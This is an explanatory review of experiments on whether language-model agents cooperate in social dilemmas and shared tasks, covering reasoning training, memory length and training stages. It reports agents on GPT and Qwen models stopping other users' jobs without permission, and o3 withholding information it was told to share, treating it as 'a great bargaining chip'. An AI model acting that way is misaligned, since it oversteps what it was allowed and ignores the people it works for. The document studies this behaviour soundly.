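|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off, then on | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

In the first two rows, o1 cooperates much less than GPT-4o, but the two models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason before answering, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to separate the two effects. V3 and R1 do share a pretrained model, but V3 already kept its points most of the time, so there wasn't much cooperation for reasoning training to remove.

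The Claude row is the closest to a controlled comparison, since it shows the same model with thinking off and on, and the cooperation rate barely changed. If working through the payoffs were enough to make a model defect, Claude's rate should have dropped as GPT-4o's did. Claude presumably did the same arithmetic but gave more weight to the other players, or to some norm about sharing. That weighting would come from its training, but not necessarily from the part that taught it to reason.

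Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o gained 3,932 points over what they would have had by keeping everything, and groups of o1 gained 740. These figures fit a maximum gain of 4,000, which a group would reach if all four players contributed every round. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but the more copies of o1 a group contained, the less the group earned overall. The free-riding also spread to GPT-4o, which contributed less as the rounds went on.

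### Paying to punish or reward

People often keep public goods going by punishing free-riders. The punisher also gives something up, which creates a second dilemma, because everyone would prefer that someone else did the punishing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven copies of a model this option over 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions. It then chose how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

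The direct responders (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3) contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and almost never free-rode, while the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. o1-mini contributed the least, giving five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and usually joined the group without sanctions. Most of the direct responders nearly always chose the group with sanctions and handed out rewards there, whereas human players in the original experiment mainly punished. In theory, rewards are better for the group, because a reward moves a token from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment destroys four.

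The results for o3-mini fit the paper's title less well. Its contributions rose with reasoning effort at test time, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, but its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens per round to 41.5 and then 37.0. The last figure is below the 40 tokens that agents earn if nobody contributes, probably because o3-mini punished almost as often as it rewarded at high effort. The high-effort figures come from a single run and may not replicate, but they suggest that an agent can contribute generously and still make its group worse off.

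Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also left the goal out of their prompts, and the models' explanations show what goals they assumed. In one, o1-mini correctly wrote that without sanctions, contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Llama 3.3's stated aim was to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Without rewards, this reasoning is mistaken, because with seven members a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the giver. Llama also wrote that a large contribution might attract rewards, which might have made up the difference. Still, some of the cooperation by direct responders seems to have rested on bad arithmetic, and better reasoning should remove that cooperation.

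### Newer models defect without reasoning

Those models are now old, and the contrast between the two types has since faded. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game in which the giver again gets back half of each contribution. In single rounds, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, defected both with and without reasoning. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, though in the public goods game it kept its points in about 80% of cases.

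GPT-4o had contributed 96 times out of 100 in Li and Shirado's experiment. The biggest of several differences between the two experiments is probably that Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. They also had all the models except the non-reasoning Gemini write a chain of thought.

Tewolde and colleagues speculate that even direct responders now defect because developers train all modern models on reasoning traces. This is plausible, since Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, was trained this way. A simpler explanation is that anyone told to maximise their own points in a one-round game should defect, and a capable model may reach that answer without writing out any reasoning.

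They were mainly interested in rules that make cooperation in each player's interest. One such rule adds a mediator, a program that decides for any player who delegates to it. Suppose that in the four-player game the mediator contributes for everyone if all four players delegate, and otherwise keeps each delegating player's points for that player. If the other three delegate, a player gets 200 points by delegating and 100 by keeping. If they don't all delegate, the mediator keeps the player's points, just as the player would have, so delegating is never worse than keeping.

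A contract attaches payments to actions. For example, if a player who keeps their points has to pay the other three players 20 points each, that player pays 60 points and gains only 50. In the experiment, the models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to use.

The table shows average earnings on a scale where 0 is what players get if they all defect and 1 is what they get if they all cooperate. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earn more gradually replace the others.

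| Rule added to the game | Mixed population | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners each round, with their records visible | 0.23 to 0.32 | not measured |
| Same partner for several rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Under these rules, the models still most often justified their choices by self-interest, so the same kind of thinking that led them to defect led them to cooperate once cooperation benefited them. Switching off Gemini's reasoning again made little difference. GPT-4o was the most generous model without extra rules, but it earned the least with a mediator or a contract. It sometimes recognised the best action but chose at random to stay unpredictable.

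These remedies depend on someone to enforce them. The agents could neither refuse to pay nor take back a decision they had delegated, but two agents that meet on the open internet may have nobody to hold them to a contract.

### Differences between developers

A model's developer seems to affect cooperation more than whether the model reasons. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer explained more of the variation than size, reasoning ability or generation did. OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation, falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% as they also became better at reasoning.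 It is hard to explain both trends by a general effect of reasoning training.

The two extremes are hard to compare because the models played under different designs. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, play each other as well as fixed strategies. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated after its opponent cooperated and rarely did after its opponent defected, so its average depends heavily on its opponents. The OpenAI and Google trends don't have this problem because the models in them all played under the same design.

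Affonso also tested a few models with and without thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% or 40% of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1 was more cooperative than V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found in single rounds.

Results from longer games can't simply be combined with those from single rounds, because memory and retaliation also affect how agents play. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models adjust more to a partner's strategy than instruction-tuned models do. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that written reasoning can make cooperation collapse in some repeated games.

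### Agents working for different people

Agents at work usually each have a user with a request, and the requests compete for a budget or a calendar. The agents rarely see a table of payoffs. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built four such situations and compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. The agents had no stated common goal, but a sensible compromise was usually available.

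In one situation, 4 to 16 agents working for researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for a single Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Only 10% of agents in the largest Sonnet teams ever acted, and the agents weren't taking the whole budget for themselves.

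Agents running on GPT and Qwen models behaved in a way that looks selfish. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the agents had permission, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. If the best outcome requires stopping a low-value job, an agent that leaves everyone's jobs alone can be worse for the group than one that interferes.

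In another situation, assistants filled a shared food order or booked a trip together, and one user had made a request, such as paying more than an even share so that the others could pay less. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message had reached its context (the text it could read) before it committed in only 47% to 67% of cases. Agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in their context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it wasn't.

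Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams now honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62% and 30%. Agents often overrode a friend's request because they hadn't read the message, but they also broke many requests they had seen. The experiments didn't vary reasoning training, so they can't show whether it makes either failure more likely.

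### When helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* has the most direct test of whether agents are unwilling or merely unable to help. Ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The agents start with 100 pieces of information divided between them, and each agent always has two tasks that need four particular pieces each. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes.

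Sending costs nothing, and the sender keeps its copy. An agent earns money only from the tasks it submits itself, so it neither gains nor loses by answering a request. But every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others. The best policy for an agent is therefore to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit as soon as it can. A program that follows this policy completes 204 tasks.

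A model could fall short of the optimum because its agents don't send what others ask for, or because they ask for the wrong things and fail to submit tasks. To tell these apart, the researchers automated one side at a time. With automated requests, software asks for every missing piece, and the agents only have to send pieces and submit tasks. With automated replies, software answers every request truthfully, and the agents only have to ask and submit. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the optimum.

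| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 have nearly opposite weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash does well when software makes the requests, so it readily shares information but is bad at working out what to request. o3 reaches 94.9% when it is guaranteed answers, so it is capable of the task, but it reaches only 15.2% when it has to provide the answers.

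Other evidence also suggests that o3 was holding back. The agents wrote private thoughts in each turn, and 39.3% of o3's contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The game had no market, and a trade could achieve nothing that simply sending the pieces wouldn't. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100.

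These thoughts may be closer to explanations after the fact. The paper describes them as reasoning that came before the actions, but the required reply format puts the actions first. Explanations can also leave out the real cause. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) describes a model whose choices changed with a fact about its partner, although its chain of thought didn't clearly give that fact as the reason.

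The experiment can't show whether reasoning training makes models more likely to withhold information, mainly because nearly all the models tested were reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 4 can run with or without reasoning, and GPT-4.1 mini, the only clear direct responder, came last. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, shared information almost perfectly, so reasoning training doesn't reliably make a model withhold it. The paper also found that general capability didn't predict performance, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

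### The case of o3-mini

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* classifies both o3 and o3-mini as models that can do the task but won't share, but the evidence is much weaker for o3-mini. With nothing automated, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests, more than any other model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. It seems to have failed mainly by asking for too little. Automating the requests should therefore have helped it, but its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2%.

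A sudden loss of goodwill does not explain this well. When requests were automated, o3-mini still answered 76.5% of them. Its rate of submitting tasks for which it already had all four pieces fell further, from 95.4% to 60.7%. Submitting a finished task benefits the agent as well as the group, so even a selfish agent would do it at once. Each failure to submit also holds up later work, because an agent has only two tasks at a time and gets no new one until it submits.

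o3-mini seems more likely to have lost track than to have withheld information on purpose. Each round, the software requests every missing piece from every agent that holds it, and messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. An agent may also fail to notice the answer to a request it didn't make itself. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's private thoughts mentioned withholding, even though they came from low-output runs that averaged just 27 completed tasks. The sharing bonus raised its output by only 20%, less than the 25% it gained from a prompt that spelled out the best policy.

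The same doubt applies less strongly to o3. It submitted only 42.6% of its finished tasks when requests were automated, but all of them when replies were automated. So part of o3's 15.2% is also due to something other than withholding, although the talk of leverage and the large effect of the bonus make unwillingness much more likely in its case.

The share of requests answered is also a poor measure of willingness, because when several agents hold the same piece, only one needs to reply. DeepSeek-R1, given the prompt with the best policy, answered 57% of requests and still reached 82% of the optimum. A cleaner test would automate the submissions as well as the requests and ask only one holder for each piece, so that the agents would decide only whether to send it.

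### Is defection a mistake?

Li and Shirado regard o1's behaviour as a failure of social intelligence, and the group results support this view. Reasoning left each of the four agents in a group with less than a fifth of the available gain, which is a poor result even by their own standards. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning models may have inherited a zero-sum outlook from research on games such as poker. This seems far-fetched for a model like R1, whose reasoning training rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems.

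A better argument is that the players were copies of one model. If four copies are bound to choose alike, each gets either 200 points or 100, and a selfish agent should prefer 200. Decision theorists disagree about whether that is a good reason to contribute, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the others'. In any case, Li and Shirado's prompt didn't tell the agents who the other players were.

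There is good evidence that newer reasoning models understand the payoffs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a control called the harmony game, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma except that cooperating always earns a player more. Three recent reasoning models cooperated in every round, while three older direct responders did so only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, treated defecting again as safer because its partner had a competitive reputation and both had defected in the previous round. Defecting in this game is a mistake that leaves both players worse off.

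The models in this comparison are a generation apart, so they differ in many ways besides reasoning. When de Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' thinking, those models still did better than the older ones, so some of the improvement probably comes from training. Whatever the cause, a model that defects in a dilemma and cooperates in the harmony game has understood both games and does what earns it the most points.

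Whether it should try to earn points for itself depends on the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own points, so an agent that contributed in a single round would have been ignoring its instructions. Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated a goal. In those studies, o1 defected because it assumed that a player wants points for itself, not because it miscalculated or disobeyed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have assumed something else. Many people would make o1's assumption too, but it's a worrying default in an agent that will work alongside others on loosely specified jobs.

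In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* the goal was explicit and shared, so nobody can defend o3's conduct as correct reasoning about its payoff. Either o3 didn't adopt the goal, or it did and wrongly believed that bargaining would serve it. The bonus doesn't show which, because money paid to a sender may also count towards the total that o3 was told to maximise. The prompt that stated the best policy is better evidence, because it explicitly told agents to send information to anyone who asked, and o3's answer rate still went from 60% to 57%. Its output rose by 83%, but apparently mostly because it submitted more of its finished tasks. On balance this looks like a failure to follow instructions, subject to the caveat about redundant replies.

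An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the four-player game to two checkpoints from the same lineage, one with reasoning training and one with only instruction tuning. Each would play with no stated goal, with instructions to maximise its own points, and with instructions to maximise the group's. A harmony version of the game would catch mistakes about the payoffs. If the checkpoints differed only when the prompt stated no goal, reasoning training would have changed the goal the model assumes, and a developer could correct that with one sentence in the prompt. The problem would be much more serious if the reasoning-trained checkpoint still kept its points after being told to maximise the group's.

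## Repeated games, memory and the stages of training

In a single round of the four-player game, an agent can keep its points without consequences because the others cannot respond. But agents that work together usually meet again. If the others can respond next time, contributing can be the better choice even for an agent that cares only about its own points.

It helps to count in units of the 100 points that each player starts with. A player earns 2 per round if all four contribute and 1 if nobody does. A player who keeps its points while the other three contribute earns 2.5. Suppose the others contribute until someone defects and then never contribute again, and let δ be the chance, after each round, that another round follows. A player who always contributes can expect 2 now, 2δ from the next round, 2δ² from the one after that, and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects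 at once gets 2.5 now and 1 in every later round. Contributing is at least as good when

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 2.5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 2.5 − 1.5δ, so an agent does at least as well by contributing whenever the chance of another round is at least 1/3.

In the main experiments on repeated play, agents are told that the chance of another round is 99%, so they can expect 99 more. If the others responded to a defection by never contributing again, the defector would gain 0.5 points once and then lose 1 in each of those rounds. Even if they stopped for only one round, contributing would earn more than defecting whenever the chance of another round was above 1/2. In a one-round game, an agent that maximises its own points has to defect, and Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models do so with or without reasoning. In the repeated game,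 such an agent doesn't have to defect, but it still may, because contributing only loses points if the others never contribute whatever it does.

Agents can only respond to what they can see, so if they have no record of earlier rounds, a defection has no consequences. A record of one round is enough for an agent to copy what its partner did last time, and a longer record shouldn't harm an agent that can ignore the parts it doesn't need.

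### More history, less cooperation

In practice, a longer record often harms cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, published in May 2026, seven models played four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. The agents could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. Their prompt included the 99% chance and instructions to maximise their own long-run total and write a short chain of thought before each move.

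The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims match, both players get that amount. If they differ, the player with the lower claim gets that claim plus 2, and the other player gets the lower claim minus 2. The cooperative choice is to claim 5, but claiming 4 against a partner's 5 earns 6. By the same calculation as before, cooperation can be in a player's interest in this game if the chance of another round is at least 1/4. The threshold is 1/2 for the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game.

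When agents couldn't see each other's past moves, every model except Mistral 7B cooperated in fewer than 12% of its decisions in the public goods and trust games, as the theory predicts. Cooperation generally rose a great deal once agents could see two rounds. But as the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, by between 3 percentage points (Mistral 7B in the trust game) and 85 (GPT-OSS-120B in the same game). In the other ten, it stayed above 90%.

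Prompt length doesn't cause the low cooperation. In the trust game, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama 3.3's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, and Gemma 3 12B's from 9.5% to 84.0%. Llama 3.3 cooperated 50.8% of the time when it could see only two real rounds, so a long record of good behaviour worked better than a short real one. With 40 real rounds among the 80, most of the benefit disappeared. GPT-OSS-20B recovered only to 36.3% even with two real rounds, so a better record doesn't restore cooperation in every model.

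Results from groups with unequal memories suggest that cooperation depends on what each agent sees, as well as on what has happened in the game. Two copies of GPT-OSS-20B that could see 80 rounds played the public goods game with a third copy that could see only two rounds. The short-memory copy contributed 37.7% of the time and the other two 5.0%, although all three had played the same game. Mistral 7B showed a similar but smaller gap, while Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 showed almost none.

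Longer memory often reduces cooperation, but it can increase it in some models. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, put 100 agents in a two-dimensional space, where they moved around and played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. When agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash could see three past encounters with each neighbour instead of none, their cooperation rate fell from 90% to 8%. Agents running on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from the same developer, cooperated about 28% of the time with no memory, and more with longer memory.

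### Leaving out the chain of thought

The researchers also reran the four games, instructing the agents to output only a move. The table shows some of the cooperation rates, in percent, with 2 and 80 visible rounds.

| Model and game | Reasoning, 2 | Reasoning, 80 | No reasoning, 2 | No reasoning, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, trust | 50.8 | 6.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, traveller's | 88.9 | 8.0 | 96.8 | 85.2 |
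| Mistral 7B, public goods | 74.9 | 50.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 82.6 | 45.8 | 99.6 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, public goods | 74.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's | 92.1 | 20.6 | 96.8 | 25.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust | 92.7 | 7.3 | 90.6 | 1.6 |

Of the 18 combinations in which cooperation fell from 2 to 80 rounds, 14 had a smaller drop without a chain of thought, one had the same drop and three had a larger one. These counts slightly overstate the benefit of omitting the chain of thought. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 12B never cooperated in the public goods game at either length, so its cooperation couldn't fall, and it hardly cooperated in the trust game. Still, cooperation by Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder fell little unless they had to write about the past before acting. One possible explanation is that listing a partner's defections gives a model a reason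 to retaliate.

Of the seven models, only OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models were released as reasoning models, and leaving out the chain of thought helped them least. The instruction not to explain may not have stopped them from reasoning in a hidden section first. They also lost the most cooperation with the longer history. Averaged over the four games, cooperation fell by 44 points for the smaller model and 59 for the larger, compared with 11 to 24 for the other five. This fits the idea that reasoning training makes the curse worse. But it is weak evidence, because both models come from one developer, and Affonso found that the developer accounts for much of the variation in cooperation.

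### Training a model to look ahead

If writing about the past hurts cooperation, agents might cooperate more when they write about the future. Reasoning in the ten stable combinations contained a larger share of forward-looking words, such as "long-term" and "reputation", than reasoning in the other 18. That could be because agents write about cooperation when they are cooperating. To test whether the reasoning itself affects cooperation, the researchers trained a model on forward-looking reasoning. This is the most direct trial so far of using reasoning training to increase cooperation.

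The researchers collected reasoning that six models had written while playing the public goods game. Llama 3.3 scored 12,000 of these traces from 0 to 10 for how much they looked ahead, how coherent they were and how specifically they used the history. The researchers kept traces that scored at least 9 for looking ahead, 9 for coherence and 7 for specific use of the history. They also required more forward-looking than defensive words and limited the number of traces with nearly the same opening. They trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 of the remaining traces, using a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They used the usual next-token loss, with more weight on the traces that scored best for looking ahead and using the history.

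The table shows the cooperation rate with 80 visible rounds, in percent.

| Game | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (used in training) | 50.3 | 99.9 | +49.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 | +14.7 |
| Trust | 34.8 | 100.0 | +65.2 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 | +79.3 |

The gains are very large, and three of the four games were not used in training. The results for the traveller's dilemma are less stable than they appear in the table. At some other history lengths, between 12% and 25% of runs collapsed into mutual undercutting.

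The main objection is that 98% of the training traces ended in a cooperative move. The researchers selected traces for their style, not their moves, but the two were so closely correlated that the model could have learned to cooperate without learning to look ahead. They reply that the model also cooperated in games with other labels. The cooperative move is A0 in the public goods game but A3 in the traveller's dilemma, where A0 is the lowest claim. A model that had only learned to write "A0" would therefore have done very badly in the traveller's dilemma.

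This reply rules out the crudest form of copying. The trust game is weaker evidence, because its cooperative move is also A0. The model may still have learned something between a label and a skill, such as a habit of choosing whatever is best for everyone and writing a suitable justification. The near-perfect scores fit this explanation rather well. An agent that looks ahead should stop contributing if its partners never reciprocate, but the trained model played only against copies of itself, so it is not known whether it would stop.

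The only comparison was with the untrained model. Three more training arms would help to separate the explanations:

- The same moves with the reasoning deleted would show how much the model gains from seeing 98% cooperation.
- Reasoning of the same length that looks back at past rounds, but ends in cooperation equally often, would test whether the style matters.
- Forward-looking reasoning that ends in defection half the time would show whether the style has any effect without the endings.

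An arm trained on mathematical reasoning would test the strongest version of the claim, that solo reasoning training carries over to cooperation. The crossed design would also require testing every arm with reasoning off, because the untrained Mistral 7B already cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game with 80 rounds visible. Turning reasoning off therefore helped as much as the training in those two games, and the training did more only in the other two.

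Even with these doubts, the experiment shows that imitating reasoning about cooperation can make a model much more cooperative towards its own copies. What a model is taught probably matters a great deal. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun (2025) took agents through a curriculum of increasingly complex games, and their payoffs in a repeated public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%. Madmoun attributes the drop to "learned pessimism" from a curriculum that emphasised games in which defection is the stable outcome.

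### Seven lineages at three stages

Mistral 7B was trained specifically for the experiment. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of ordinary training by following seven released lineages through three checkpoints each: the base model, the model after supervised tuning, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. The study appeared in October 2026 and shares several authors with *The Memory Curse*.

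Copies of each checkpoint played seven games for 200 rounds, with either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds visible. The prompt again gave a 99% chance of another round, and the agents again wrote a rationale before each move. Liu, Du and colleagues averaged results across the six games with only two possible moves and reported the traveller's dilemma separately. When the visible history grew from 2 to 40 rounds, the cooperation rate fell by about 1 point for base models, 8 points after supervised tuning and 11 points after preference or reward training.

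Most of the change thus appears with supervised tuning, which adds 6.9 points to the decline compared with base models, though the 95% interval only just excludes zero. The last stage adds another 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. The results also differ widely between lineages. The table shows the change in the cooperation rate, in points, when the longer history is visible.

| Lineage | Main reasoning training | Base | Supervised | Preference or reward |
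|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | None | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| Olmo 3 | Imitation | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Imitation | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 | None | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| DeepSeekMath | Imitation, then GRPO | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| Zephyr | None | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| InternLM2 | None | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |

"None" means that no training stage was devoted mainly to reasoning, though ordinary instruction data often includes some worked solutions. The decline after supervised tuning averages 10.0 points in the three lineages with reasoning training and 6.7 in the other four. This difference is small, and so few lineages make it weak evidence. SmolLM2 had no reasoning training and has the largest decline at that stage, so a model can develop the curse without it.

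DeepSeekMath is the most relevant model family because its last training stage is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In the public goods game with 40 rounds visible, the base model contributed 99% of the time, the supervised model 36% and the final model 4%. In the assurance game, where joining a project earns each player more than staying out as long as enough others join, the rate fell less, from 99% to 82% and then 75%. The final model usually kept its points in the first game and joined in the second, so its choices seem to depend partly on which option earns it more. On this evidence, reinforcement learning on solo problems made the model less likely to help others when helping lowers its own score.

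A second test, on Nemotron-Cascade, gave a different result. NVIDIA, its developer, also released checkpoints from later stages, and Liu, Du and colleagues ran the six games on all seven checkpoints with slightly different payoffs. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

| Checkpoint after | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 60.9 | 54.5 | −6.4 |
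| Supervised tuning | 56.4 | 45.8 | −10.6 |
| Human-preference rewards | 58.6 | 38.7 | −19.9 |
| Instruction-following rewards | 67.6 | 55.9 | −11.7 |
| Mathematics rewards | 69.1 | 57.5 | −11.6 |
| Code rewards | 63.1 | 55.5 | −7.5 |
| Software-repair rewards | 64.7 | 54.3 | −10.4 |

Rewarding correct mathematics hardly changed cooperation. Among the reward stages, the largest changes with 40 rounds visible came from rewarding what people prefer, which lowered cooperation by 7 points, and from rewarding precise instruction-following, which raised it by 17. If reinforcement learning on mathematics generally made models selfish, the mathematics stage should have lowered cooperation noticeably. The discrepancy with DeepSeekMath may arise because DeepSeekMath is a specialist model from 2024 with little other training, while Nemotron-Cascade had already been through three broader stages before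 its mathematics stage. It may also be due to chance, since each lineage is only one training run.

Neither lineage includes a comparison copy given the same amount of training on something other than mathematics. Every checkpoint also wrote a rationale first, so these games cover only the "reasoning on" half of the crossed design.

### Are base models cooperative or indifferent?

With 40 rounds visible, base models cooperated more on average than the later checkpoints in all six games. But in several games their average was close to 50% and barely responded to the payoffs. In the donation game, each of three players can give up points to benefit the other two. As the total benefit to the others fell from 2.4 points per point given up to 1.1, the base models' average cooperation rate stayed between 53% and 54%. The supervised models' average was far lower, at 13% to 16%.

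In the donation game, most of the base models gave either very often or almost never, so their average of 54% is misleading as a sign of indifference. The base models of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 gave between 89% and 100% of the time, while those of Olmo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade gave less than 2%. Only InternLM2, at 42%, and Zephyr, at 48%, were near the middle.

Ignoring the payoffs doesn't prove indifference either. Even when the benefit is only 1.1 points per point spent, giving can raise a player's total score if the chance of another round is at least 10/11, or about 91%. At 99%, a player who reciprocates well could reasonably give at every payoff in the experiment. Comparing a model's choices across games is a better test. InternLM2's base model joined the project in the assurance game 41% of the time, almost exactly as often as it gave in the donation game. If it can't distinguish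 a game where joining may earn points immediately from one where giving always takes points from the giver, its choices are very weak evidence about cooperation.

SmolLM2's base model fails the same check in another way. It made the cooperative move about 99% of the time or more in all five symmetric two-move games, but in the traveller's dilemma it nearly always made the lowest claim, which is the least cooperative one. A habit of picking the first option would explain both results if the options came in the same order as in *The Memory Curse*, where the first option, A0, is the cooperative move in the two-move games but the lowest claim in the traveller's dilemma. The base models of DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 may have a weaker form of this habit, since they also made fairly low claims.

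These three lineages account for most of the apparent loss of cooperation in the public goods game. Their base models contributed more than 98% of the time, and supervised tuning reduced that to between 36% and 38%. Among the other four lineages, supervised tuning lowered the contribution rate only in Olmo 3, by 3 points, and raised it in the other three, including from 16% to 53% in Nemotron-Cascade. Much of the apparent loss in this game may therefore be the loss of a response pattern that happened to match the cooperative answer.

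The same problem affects the memory result. A model that picks the first option regardless of the prompt will not react to a longer history, and SmolLM2's base model didn't. Some of the increase in the curse after supervised tuning may therefore come from models starting to respond to the history at all. But the increase also appears in the two lineages whose base models clearly distinguished between games. The base models of Olmo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade nearly always joined in the assurance game and almost never donated in the donation game. Supervised tuning still made the longer history more harmful, by 15 points in Olmo 3 and 5 in Nemotron-Cascade. Both lineages also had reasoning training, so they leave open whether ordinary instruction tuning would have had the same effect.

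### Giving every checkpoint the same past

When copies of a checkpoint play each other, the history they read consists of their own earlier moves. A slightly less cooperative model therefore produces a less cooperative history, and reading it makes the model less cooperative still. The decline with longer memory could come from a stronger reaction to the same history or from a less cooperative history. To separate these explanations, Liu, Du and colleagues gave different checkpoints identical histories and asked each for a single move.

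In one test, the researchers gave all 21 checkpoints invented records of earlier rounds. The records followed seven patterns, such as everyone cooperating throughout, or nobody cooperating for 20 rounds and then everyone doing so. Each prompt included the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of a pattern, or no record at all. The prompt said either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another and that the goal was to earn the most points in the long run.

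An agent that follows the repeated-game calculation should cooperate more when another round is likely than in the final round. The models did so in a game about sharing a limited resource. The share that took only a little rose by 6 percentage points for base models, 14 after supervised tuning and 25 after preference or reward training. This suggests that later training made the models more responsive to the prospect of future rounds, at least in this game. In the public goods game, the instructions made almost no difference. The models contributed 73.7% of the time in the final round, where keeping always earns more, and 73.2% when another round was likely.

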